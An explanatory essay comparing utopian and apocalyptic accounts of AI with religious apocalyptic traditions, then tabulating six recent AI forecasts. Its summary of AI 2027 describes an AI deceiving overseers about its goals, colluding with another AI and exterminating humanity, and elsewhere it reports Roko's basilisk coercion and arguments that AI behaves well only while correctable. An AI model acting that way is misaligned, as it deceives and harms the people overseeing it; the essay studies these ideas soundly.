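# The shared structure of utopian and apocalyptic accounts of transformative technology

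## What are the utopian and apocalyptic accounts of technology, and what is their religious model?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to bring an age of abundance in which people leave their mortal bodies and live on as software. Others expect an AI far cleverer than any human to escape human control and kill everyone. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares the two predictions and finds in them the outline of a much older religious story, in which a corrupt world passes through catastrophe into paradise.

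A utopian account of a technology describes a future in which the technology removes the main evils of human life, such as disease, scarcity and death. An apocalyptic account describes a future in which the technology ends humanity or civilisation. Both concern transformative technology, meaning technology that people expect to change the conditions of human life at least as much as farming or industry did. People have made both kinds of claim about nuclear energy and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), and they now make them mostly about AI. Much of the argument is about superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

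### The religious vocabulary

"Utopia" comes from the title of Thomas More's 1516 book about an imaginary island, and now means an ideal society. "Apocalypse" comes from the Greek *apokalypsis*, which *Definitions of "Apocalypse, Millennialism / Millenarianism and Messianism"* (Rowland, 2017) translates as "revelation", "unveiling" and "disclosure". The word appears at the start of the Book of Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible, where God sends an angel to show a man named John "what must soon take place".

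Biblical scholars also use "apocalypse" to name a genre. John Collins's 1979 definition, reprinted on the study website Catholic Resources, has three main parts: a being from another world gives a revelation to a human, the revelation describes a salvation to come at the end of time, and it discloses a second, supernatural world. Under this definition, a text that ended with the destruction of the earth, without salvation, would not qualify.

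The word "apocalypse" acquired its modern sense late. CDAMM, the online *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements*, cites an early example from 1894 and another from 1940, when an American magazine described Washington as preoccupied with "the threat of apocalypse across the Atlantic". Most people who use the word today mean a catastrophe caused by humans or nature, whether or not a new world follows. The phrase "apocalyptic account" has this modern sense. The ancient texts end with a new world that comes after the catastrophe.

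Eschatology, a broader term than "apocalypse", covers any beliefs about the end of history or of the world. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci uses it to keep the two senses of "apocalypse" apart. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, he argues that Hollywood disaster films are eschatological rather than apocalyptic because they show the end of the old times without the beginning of new ones. He thinks ancient believers were "fundamentally optimistic" about where history was going, however bad their own times were.

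Millennialism is the expectation that the present order will soon give way to a perfected one on earth. The name comes from the Latin for a thousand, after a passage in Revelation in which Christ and the resurrected martyrs reign for a thousand years before the last judgement. Similar hopes occur outside Christianity. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) gives the examples of the Mahdi in Islam and Maitreya, the next Buddha. It also describes Catherine Wessinger's classification of these movements by how the better order arrives. In catastrophic millennialism, the present order must first collapse. In progressive millennialism, people build the better order through their own work, typically under divine guidance. In avertive millennialism, people can prevent a great catastrophe and win salvation together if they respond in the right way. Warnings about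 AI that come with a remedy, such as solving the problem of control before the machines grow too strong, fit the avertive type better than the catastrophic one.

Susannah Crockford, in CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, applies the same vocabulary to secular beliefs that new technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race. Crockford groups these beliefs around two predictions, human immortality and a "singularity" in technological progress, and observes that people can see either one as good or bad. For example, people could see the merging of human minds with computers as perfecting humans or as leaving no humans at all.

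### The argument from self-improving machines

The singularity is the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict the future. The term comes from cosmology, where it means the place inside a black hole at which the known laws of physics fail. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician who had worked on the first atomic bombs, applied it to history in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann does not seem to have had thinking machines in mind, but Alan Turing had written about them in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records his prediction that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them at some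 stage to take control.

What turned these remarks into an argument was a paper by the statistician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which appeared in 1965. The reasoning is short:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can, and those machines could design better ones again.
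4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers credits Good's paper with first setting out the basic argument for an intelligence explosion.

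The four steps concern only the machines' power, not their goals or whom they would serve, so they lead to paradise or ruin depending on whether the condition about docility holds. Good leaned towards hope, and wrote in his paper's abstract that "the survival of man" depended on building the machine early. He also said, at least half joking, that people would probably construct this *deus ex machina* (the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage to settle the plot) in their own image.

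Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the argument at a NASA symposium and gave the singularity its present meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) supports Good's third step by comparing humans with other animals. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

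Vinge was much less sure than Good that such a machine would be docile. He wrote that it would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He listed the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result and, a few pages later, immortality as another.

The third step of the argument is weak because it assumes that each round of improvement will lead to another without running into an obstacle. CDAMM reports that the AI researcher François Chollet objected in 2017 that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and is not a single quantity that a machine can increase. He argued that bottlenecks and diminishing returns would keep progress roughly linear. He also held that an AI program can handle only the one kind of task it was designed for. General-purpose models have since made that claim outdated, but his argument about bottlenecks does not depend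 on it.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who later joined Google, predicted the singularity with a different argument from Good's, though people often confuse the two. He started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and generalised it into a "Law of Accelerating Returns" that covers technology and culture as a whole. He extended the curve to reach a date of about 2045. Good's argument does not extrapolate from a trend or predict a date, so it could be sound even if Moore's law failed. It depends on machines being able to redesign themselves, which Moore's law would not prove even if it held perfectly.

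### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

The best-known comparison between AI and religion is mainly about Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, which are alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular science books on robotics and AI, chiefly Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, gives the page references.

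Alienation comes first because it creates the need for everything else. Jews and Christians wrote the ancient apocalypses between the second century BCE and the first century CE, when Greeks and then Romans ruled Israel. In these texts good and evil are at war, and evil appears to be winning. In 1 Enoch, a Jewish apocalypse, the faithful complain, "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail." Geraci adds that the writers need not have been poor or powerless, since death troubled everybody and foreign rule raised hard questions about God's covenant for prosperous Jews too.

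Moravec and Kurzweil object instead that humans learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think. Moravec wrote that the worst thing about a person's death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function." Geraci sees a dualism here that plays the same role as the ancient division between good and evil. In this dualism, value lies in the mind, which the body limits and eventually destroys.

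Both the religious and the technological accounts promise a new world. Ancient believers expected God to defeat evil soon and to found a kingdom without it. The idea grew over several centuries. In the Book of Isaiah, God promises to create new heavens and a new earth, which Geraci reads as a metaphor. In 1 Enoch and Revelation, the first heaven actually passes away and another replaces it. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new world is a virtual one of intelligent machines and human minds, which opens up once machine intelligence has overtaken human intelligence. Moravec describes two stages. Intelligent machines first give people a "comfortable tribalism" akin to life in the Garden of Eden, and later people move into cyberspace for good. Revelation also has two stages, with a thousand-year reign before the new heaven and the new earth. In the technological accounts, machine minds finally spread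 through space and turn the cosmos into one enormous computer, as "dumb" matter becomes what Kurzweil calls "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

People cannot enter the new world as they are and need purified bodies. For the ancient writers the obstacle is sin, which taints human beings, so they need glorified, angelic bodies to live in the kingdom for ever. Paul expected the change to happen all at once: at the last trumpet the dead will rise and everyone will be changed, as CDAMM's *Pauline Apocalypticism and the Pastoral Epistles* summarises his first letter to the Corinthians. In the AI books the obstacle is biology and the remedy is "uploading", the copying of a mind from a brain into a machine. Moravec and Kurzweil argue that a person is a pattern of activity in the brain and not a particular body, so an exact copy of the pattern is the same person. Machines can run the copy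 anywhere and make as many more as they like, so the person need never die. Uploaded minds would live in robots at first and later do without physical bodies, since in a virtual environment, as Kurzweil puts it, "a virtual body will do just fine". The same premise allows for resurrection, because a good enough simulation of a dead person would be that person. If a copy is not the same person, uploading provides neither immortality nor resurrection.

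Geraci adds two similarities to the three elements. Both sets of writers think the change is near and inevitable. In the ancient texts, God has settled the course of history in advance, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil think it follows an evolutionary law of progress that human choices do little to alter.

The comparison is strong where it has many page references, and the three elements do recur, but it has limits. Nearly all the AI writers reject the God of the Bible. They also regard the present order as ignorant and inadequate, as CDAMM points out, whereas the ancient writers regarded it as evil. Many ancient apocalypses contain a judgement on the wicked, which is not among Geraci's three elements; including it would have made the fit looser. His authors do not all agree with one another either. Kevin Warwick, a roboticist, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.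 Geraci analyses a small and influential group of popular books, and he acknowledges that their claims have little to do with daily work in the field. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before.

Geraci's model fits the utopian account, which has a bad present, a turning point and a glorious future. A larger gap is that it does not straightforwardly fit the prediction that AI will exterminate humanity, after which nothing good happens to anyone. By his own definition, that prediction is eschatological but not apocalyptic. Thelot closes the gap by making the threat of extinction the climax of a longer plot, in which somebody averts it (in the AI version, the researcher who works out how to give the machine human values) and utopia follows. Only a part-by-part comparison can settle whether the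 pessimists' texts really have this plot.

### Hope and despair

The anthropologist Beth Singler, who approaches the two accounts through the people who hold them, points out that an apocalypse in the classical sense already includes utopian hopes, often for a select minority whom the speakers themselves define. In Revelation, for example, 144,000 people carry God's seal on their foreheads. CenSAMM likewise reports that early studies of millennialism took collective salvation to mean, typically, the survival and vindication of a chosen group. Believers who expected to be among the saved could therefore look forward to the end of the world without contradiction.

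Singler distinguishes "existential hope" from "existential despair". "Existential" here refers to humanity's continued existence, as it does in "existential risk", a risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss. She found existential hope at a two-day conference in Britain in 2016, where a student philosophical society had gathered fifty or sixty people to discuss the good and how technology could promote it. Many of the ideas there were transhumanist, meaning that they favoured using technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. One speaker argued for "phasing out suffering" by altering human beings to be happier from birth. Others discussed a future without death, in which humanity would have to leave the Earth, perhaps in a form nobody today would recognise as human. The speakers did not address what overpopulation would do to the planet before then.

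Her example of despair comes from LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking founded by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2010 a member called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that aims to end suffering and help humans flourish. The sooner it exists, the more good it can do, so it has a reason to pressure people in the past who could have sped up its creation. It could do this by punishing everyone who had heard of this possibility and failed to help, including the dead, whom it could simulate. Anyone who read the post and didn't help could therefore be punished. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Other members noticed the resemblance to hell, and a few said they had already come across the idea in Sunday school.

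Roko's machine is both a saviour and a tormentor, and it torments people because it is so intent on saving them. Singler explains such pairings by arguing that anxiety underlies both hope and dread. The people at the conference hoped for a new kind of human because they found the present kind intolerable, and fear of the machine often led people to act, for instance by working to make a future superintelligence friendly. She closely observed two small communities that she chose for their contrast, though they were rather similar, mostly young, male and white. Her evidence shows how hope and dread work inside such groups but not how common either mood is, and LessWrong in particular has always had a good deal of hope along with the despair.

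Geraci's *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction* offers a related explanation, based on the mixture of fear and attraction that science fiction characters feel when they face intelligent machines. In 1917 the theologian Rudolf Otto described the experience of the holy in much the same terms, as dread before a God who is wholly other, combined with attraction to that God's saving grace. On this view, a very powerful and very strange being is enough to evoke both responses, without any prior anxiety, so one would expect to find both in the same person.

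### Three claims and three positions

Discussions of the likeness tend to run together three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- The resemblance claim is that utopian and apocalyptic accounts of technology look alike, and that both look like religious texts. Anyone can check it by reading the texts.
- The descent claim is that they look alike because one religious tradition produced them both. That is a claim about history, and a list of similarities cannot prove it.
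- The evidence claim is that the likeness tells us something about whether the predictions are true.

Geraci explicitly describes belief in transcendent machines and uploading as "the result of" widespread Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. He supports this by comparing the West with Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto traditions have included robots in religious life without any promise that people will escape their bodies. He concedes that almost nobody has studied the question for other traditions, such as those of India.

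Thelot infers that because warnings about AI resemble older prophecies, they matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But a warning that resembles a prophecy may still be right, and finding out requires evidence about AI itself, just as a flood warning in the language of Genesis has to be checked against the river.

Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, is more careful here. He thinks the likeness to religion casts doubt on immortal robots, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he allows that Kurzweil and Moravec, unlike a visionary, can point to technical progress that one can measure and plot. His other objections, which do not depend on the likeness, are that extrapolation cannot allow for surprises and that exponential growth cannot continue forever.

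There are three main positions on whether the utopian and apocalyptic accounts are one story or two. The first is that secular writers inherited a single religious story, including its hopes and terrors, and retold it with machines in place of God. The second is that the accounts are alike because they share a premise about the technology's power. On this view, if Good was right that machines could far surpass their makers, very good and very bad outcomes both become possible, and the two sides disagree only about control. The third is that the likeness is superficial, because any description of a large and sudden change will sound something like Revelation, and the predictions have to be judged on technical grounds. A person can hold different positions about different writers. The case for an inherited story is strongest for Moravec and Kurzweil, whose books promise a resurrection. It is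 much weaker for Good, whose four steps would read the same to someone who didn't know the Bible.

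## Do the two accounts have the same parts?

According to Thelot, the utopian and apocalyptic accounts are the same story, in which extinction threatens, somebody prevents it, and utopia follows. Six texts about AI from 2023 to 2026 can be used to check this because they range from confident hope to near-certainty of doom.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes as the leader of a movement and argues that more technology can solve any material problem. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. His blog post *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) forecasts abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, wrote a pair of essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what AI could do for health, poverty and peace if everything goes right, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026)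 describes what could go wrong.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story about the next few years with two endings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025) argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

The table compares the six texts on seven features that writers on the subject commonly attribute to both accounts.

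| Feature | Andreessen | Altman | Amodei on benefits | Amodei on dangers | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turning point | A "takeoff", but change "on the margin" | Already under way, and gradual | A threshold, then 5–10 years of change | A "rite of passage" of some years | One decision in late 2027 | The first superintelligence |
| Change that spares nothing | Prices, energy, population; people stay as they are | Work and science; family life stays | Health, economy, politics, work | All of society | Everything, in both endings | Everything |
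| Nearness | No date | Now and the 2030s | Possibly from 2026 | Perhaps 1–2 years | 2027 to 2030 | No date, but urgent |
| Inevitability | No, societies can stagnate | Mostly | Most benefits, but not the harms | The technology, but not the outcome | No, one possible future of many | No, governments can stop it |
| All-or-nothing outcome | "Grow or die" | No | No | Only in the conclusion | Yes | Yes |
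| A small group that understands or decides | A movement with "enemies" | Industry builds, society sets limits | Rejects the idea | AI companies and democracies | A committee | Few understand, governments decide |
| A generation with a unique role | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Very strongly | Yes | Yes |

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027* is the most useful of the six for this comparison because the two accounts share its first half. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI models to speed up its research. Each model helps build the next, as in Good's argument. By the spring of 2027, a model named Agent-3 programs better than the best humans, and by September its successor, Agent-4, is also better than them at AI research. Meanwhile, spies have stolen an earlier model for China, whose leading laboratory is only months behind.

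OpenBrain's staff cannot read the notation Agent-4 reasons in, and they find signs that it has deceived them about its goals. Someone leaks this to the press, and the government demands a say. A committee of company and government officials must choose between continuing to use Agent-4 and returning to weaker models, which might let China take the lead.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 after some quick fixes. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals, and officials come to rely on Agent-5 for nearly everything. Agent-5 reaches a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, and together they build a successor that serves them rather than either government. Robot factories multiply. By 2029, many diseases have cures, poverty is disappearing, and people who have lost their jobs live well on government payments. In 2030, the AI kills nearly all people with biological weapons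 because they have become an obstacle to its plans. It then expands into space, and the story ends with a glorious future for Earth's civilisation, without humans.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and catches it lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds new models that reason in plain English, so that people can check their reasoning. The government pools American computing power to stay ahead of China. The later models become superintelligent and still do what the committee wants. After a deal with China, the cures and robot factories arrive in this ending too, and people settle the solar system. A handful of officials and executives hold enormous power throughout.

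The slowdown ending fits Thelot's plot well. The race ending reverses it, with abundance first and extinction afterwards. The abundance helps cause the extinction by giving people a reason to hand over control. An ordinary person in 2029 would have more money and better medicine in either ending, and could not tell from these which ending was coming. Revelation has a slightly similar sequence, since Satan returns for a last battle after the thousand-year reign, but in Revelation the faithful win.

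Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario one of many possible futures and say they aimed to predict accurately, not to recommend anything. Everything in it depends on one vote, partly so that one story can have two endings. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The post is otherwise full of praise for the scenario, so its author was objecting to the good ending, not to the genre.

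### Turning points and dates

Altman opens by saying that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Later he writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He reconciles the two claims by saying that exponential growth looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, though it is one smooth curve.

The mathematics supports the remark. If a quantity grows as *e*^(*kt*), then waiting another *s* years only multiplies it by the constant *e*^(*ks*), so the curve has the same shape from every date once the vertical axis is rescaled. A mathematical singularity requires faster growth, enough to reach infinity at a finite date. Altman hints at something faster when he imagines AI doing a decade's research in a year, or a month, but if his smooth curve is right, it has no event horizon.

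Andreessen's account has a similar tension. He believes that "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff", but also that change happens only on the margin, where many small changes can add up to a large one. His "upward spiral" of technology and markets never ends, so it has no final event.

Amodei's essay on benefits is much more precise. His timeline starts with "powerful AI", which he defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He denies that such a system would transform the world in seconds or days. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some data does not exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits are slow to change. His account therefore has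 a threshold, but the change after it takes five to ten years.

The turning point is sharpest in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and their argument depends on it. Engineers usually make a new technology safe by learning from its failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence, so the methods have to work on the first real attempt. If failures came in small, survivable steps, this part of the argument would not hold. By contrast, deleting the talk of takeoff and event horizons from the hopeful texts would leave most of their predictions intact.

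All six texts treat the change as near, but only four name years. Andreessen gives no date. Yudkowsky and Soares also decline to give one, arguing that it is sometimes easier to predict where things will end up than when.

### How much changes

Andreessen wants prices to fall until as many as possible are effectively zero. He wants everyone to use as much energy as people in the richer countries, and then a thousand times that much. He thinks the population could pass 50 billion. Yet he says he takes "people as they are", which is odd because one section of his text is called "Becoming Technological Supermen". Altman expects the 2030s to be wildly different from any earlier time but adds that people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

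One of Geraci's elements, the purified body, is nearly missing. Altman mentions in passing that some people will probably "plug in" to computers. In his essay on dangers, Amodei says uploading might help people transcend their physical limits, but he calls its risks disquieting. He also complains that talk of uploaded minds makes forecasts sound like science fiction. The executives of the 2020s promise longer and richer lives, much less than Moravec and Kurzweil promised.

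The texts differ more over whether there is a middle ground between triumph and ruin. Andreessen writes that societies, like sharks, "grow or die", and that stagnation leads to collapse and death. Altman expects plenty of mistakes but thinks society will recover from them, and he does not present growth and collapse as the only options.

Amodei's essay on dangers sorts the risks into five kinds, most of which humanity could survive in a damaged state. One is mass unemployment with extreme concentrations of wealth, for which he proposes progressive taxes. In the conclusion, however, he writes that humanity will either build a beautiful society or succumb to "slavery and destruction". He presents this choice to urge readers to act, but his analysis does not show that these are the only two outcomes.

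Yudkowsky and Soares argue for their single outcome. They argue that engineers train an AI and do not specify its goals line by line, so it ends up with goals that nobody intended. Few such goals are best met by keeping humans happy, and nearly all are easier to pursue with more energy and matter. An AI powerful enough to take those resources would have no reason to leave people what they need to live. Critics can dispute any step, but Yudkowsky and Soares do give reasons for ruling out a middle outcome.

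### Inevitability and who decides

Yudkowsky and Soares are the least fatalistic of these writers about whether people will build superintelligence. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, and they want governments to stop the work everywhere. They regard human extinction as practically certain if nobody stops it.

Amodei holds nearly the opposite combination. He calls the coming passage "both turbulent and inevitable" and says that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for AI is so simple that it was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor, or even once they controlled fire. But he thinks the result depends on human character and determination. His company, Anthropic, is a little more guarded about one part of the process. *When AI builds itself*, an account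 of how AI is speeding up the company's work, says that AI that designs its own successors is "not inevitable", though it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

Andreessen borrows Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns and then calls for deliberate acceleration "to ensure the fulfillment" of it. A law of nature would hold without deliberate effort, so his actual view seems to be that progress will continue if people defend it. He ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks the future is open.

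The chosen few are the hardest part to identify in these accounts. Andreessen says he brings "the good news", the literal meaning of "gospel", and closes with a list of "patron saints". But he also accuses credentialed experts of "playing God" and invites everyone to join. Amodei objects to AI leaders who talk as if it were their mission to bring salvation single-handedly, "like a prophet". He still gives the people "closest to the technology" a special duty to tell the truth about it. *AI 2027* is the only account in which a small group decides the fate of the world.

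The unique role of the present generation is much easier to find. Amodei imagines thousands of planets where each species meets its "hardest and final challenge" when it learns to make machines that think. Altman believes the least likely part of the work is already done. Yudkowsky and Soares believe people now alive may be the last who can prevent the disaster. Andreessen is a partial exception. He describes a spiral that never ends, so no generation is decisive, but he does tell his readers that it is "time to build".

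Some of the likeness is in the wording. Andreessen names "intelligence and energy – ideas, and the power to make them real" as the two basic resources of progress. Two years later Altman named the same pair and explained it in almost the same words, and both men want intelligence "too cheap to meter". Andreessen also says that people are "making sand think", and Amodei uses the same image in his essay on dangers. Phrases like these spread easily among people who read one another, so their source may be more recent than the Bible.

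### Evidence from larger sets of texts

Six well-known texts may not be typical. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, sampled more systematically. The study began with 19 powerful people in AI, mostly chief executives, and 32 book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts they had published since 2017. Pérez-Urbina kept the seven authors who had written most on the subject and chose two texts by each. These 14 texts include Andreessen's manifesto and Amodei's essay on benefits.

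Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences. Twelve codes marked excessive trust in technology, such as belief in a "utopian future" or in technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. A matching set marked sentences that contradicted such beliefs, and ten more codes marked responses to concerns about AI. Weighted counts per thousand words gave each text a total *P* for statements that favour the doctrine and a total *A* for statements against it. Two scores follow:

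- Adherence is *P* − *A*.
- Balance is the smaller of *P* and *A* divided by their sum, so it runs from 0 (one-sided) to 0.5 (even).

A text with *P* = 10 and *A* = 5, for example, has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third.

The two most common beliefs were the utopian future and the inevitable march of progress, which appeared together in 10 of the 14 texts. In 13 texts the author acknowledged some risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a solution that favoured technology. Only Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged no risks. The executives differed widely. The texts with the highest and lowest adherence scores were both published in late 2023 or after, and Pérez-Urbina put Amodei's essay in a separate class of "benign techno-optimism" because it tempers great hopes with doubts and non-technical remedies.

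These figures are good evidence that hopeful texts combine utopia with inevitability, though the long ones had more room to mention both. They provide little evidence about the apocalyptic account, because the scheme has no codes for catastrophe, turning points or nearness. Most people who raise a danger go on to say what should be done about it, so the figure of 13 out of 14 is also less damning than it seems. An engineer who mentioned car crashes and then recommended better brakes would fit the same pattern.

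Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, study warnings of doom. They read tweets, interviews, books and news reports as biblical scholars would, and argue that leading voices on AI unknowingly re-enact the Hebrew prophets. "Prophetic memory" is their term for a shared template for how prophets speak, which people in a culture shaped by the Bible can use without intending to. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, warns that AI might extinguish consciousness and leave the universe in "utter darkness". They compare this to Jeremiah, who looked to the heavens and found that "they had no light". They add that a prophet of doom was a reason for hope in ancient Israel, because a warning meant that people could still avert the disaster.

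The parallel with Jeremiah is striking, but other examples are weak. The authors treat Altman's "we'll see in the coming years" as a seer's words. They concede that the phrase may sound commonplace, but argue that it matters who says it. When Harari denies being a prophet, they reply that Amos did too. If claiming to be a prophet and denying it both count as signs of prophecy, it is hard to see what a technologist could say about the future that would not fit.

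They also found part of their material by searching for AI alongside words like "apocalypse" and "end times", which guaranteed apocalyptic results. That probably explains why they regard wholly optimistic voices as "aberrations today". Pérez-Urbina, by contrast, found that five of seven executives had grown more enthusiastic over time, but neither sample can show which mood is more common.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal come closest to a direct comparison of hope with fear. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four pairs:

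- Immortality and inhumanity: AI could lengthen people's lives, but people might lose their identity on the way.
- Ease and obsolescence: machines could free people from work, but could also make them useless.
- Gratification and alienation: AI could satisfy every desire, until people no longer needed one another.
- Dominance and uprising: AI could give its owners power over others, or turn that power on them.

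In each pair, whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on control. The pairs cover much of the six texts. Altman predicts both ease and obsolescence in one sentence, where he expects whole classes of jobs to disappear while the world grows richer. Amodei worries that people could become "addicted" to AI companions. Andreessen insists that humans will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

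The pairs, however, describe hopes and fears without any particular timetable. A society could drift into obsolescence over a century without any turning point. The pairs also don't fit Yudkowsky and Soares's argument very well, since the machine there kills people because it is using the planet for something else, not because it resents its masters or is rising up against them. Cave and Dihal also sorted the works by judgement, and other readers might have come up with more or fewer pairs.

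### Features that critics read in

Utopian and apocalyptic writers both expect the transformation soon and treat one generation as special. Both also predict vast change, although the utopian writers leave more of ordinary life intact. A single turning point and an all-or-nothing outcome are much more typical of apocalyptic texts, while inevitability is much more typical of utopian ones. Critics who attribute all of these features to every writer are adding features that some texts lack.

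Altman writes in a sunny tone, but he also predicts that "some things will go really wrong" and warns that a small fault in a system with hundreds of millions of users can do great harm. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) sums up his central thesis as the view that AI is "all upside", which leaves out these warnings. thezvi, a blogger who worries about AI safety, makes a better complaint in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accusing Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when by default it will not. Altman's plan begins with "solve the alignment problem", meaning make AI reliably pursue what people want, but he says almost nothing about how to do it.

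Whether Andreessen's account is utopian depends on the definition of utopia. He writes that he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse" and names More's *Utopia* among his enemies. Meyer (2023) disputes this in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen is rejecting utopia in the sense of a planned society that requires better people. But Meyer is right that the text is utopian in another sense, since it plainly describes a future in which technology removes the main evils of life.

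Amodei is the hardest case, because he rejects the religious style more explicitly than anyone. In a footnote to the essay on dangers, he calls prophecies of salvation and of doom unhelpful "for basically the same reasons". Yet he uses religious language himself when he ends the essay with a test of humanity's "spirit and our soul". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi objects instead that Amodei poses as the reasonable man between two extremes when the situation is not symmetrical. Two forecasts can share a style even when one has much more evidence behind it.

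### Where the accounts part

What follows the catastrophe differs from text to text. Yudkowsky and Soares expect nothing that humans would value. In the race ending, a flourishing civilisation follows, but it belongs to the machines. Amodei sees "a hugely better world on the other side" of the danger, which makes his pair of essays the closest match to the ancient pattern of ordeal and renewal. Altman may not see superintelligence as the final stage. Fortune (2026) reported that he had begun, for the first time in more than a decade, to consider what comes after it.

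The writers also give incompatible advice. Andreessen tells readers to build, and calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Altman asks for an early public conversation about the limits society should set. Amodei wants to deny advanced chips to autocracies and use the time gained to build more carefully, with light regulation that can tighten if the evidence of danger grows. Yudkowsky and Soares think Andreessen's programme would kill everyone, and want an international ban that governments would enforce by military strikes on data centres if all else failed. Andreessen would regard such a ban as mass killing, because it would delay AI that could save lives.

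Kokotajlo and his co-authors originally gave no advice and offered prizes for the best counter-arguments and alternative scenarios. By July 2026 one of them, Thomas Larsen, was promoting a plan that would remove the turning point from the story. It calls for a deal between the major powers and a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

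Some of the texts are also easier to refute than others. Andreessen gives no dates and few quantities, so a bad decade would not prove him wrong, especially as he could blame it on his enemies. Altman does give dates. He predicted that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would arrive in 2026, and early that year Amodei reported that models were making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Altman also thought 2027 might bring robots that could do real-world tasks. *AI 2027* is the easiest to refute because it lays out events month by month, at least until its endings diverge. After that, good news no longer counts against the race ending, because the AI in that ending provides good news until it is ready to act.

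Yudkowsky and Soares would be decisively refuted if a superintelligence made by present methods left everyone alive. No one could run that test safely, and if they are right, no one would survive to record the result. Their premises are easier to examine. Amodei thinks one of them, that an AI would pursue a single narrow goal, already looks doubtful because existing models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. He accuses the pessimists of mistaking "a vague conceptual argument" for proof, though he thinks AI could become dangerous in other, stranger ways. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's behavior while humans can still correct it is poor evidence of what it will do when they can't. If so, reassuring results from today's models should do very little to change their minds, and it is not clear what kind of result should do more.

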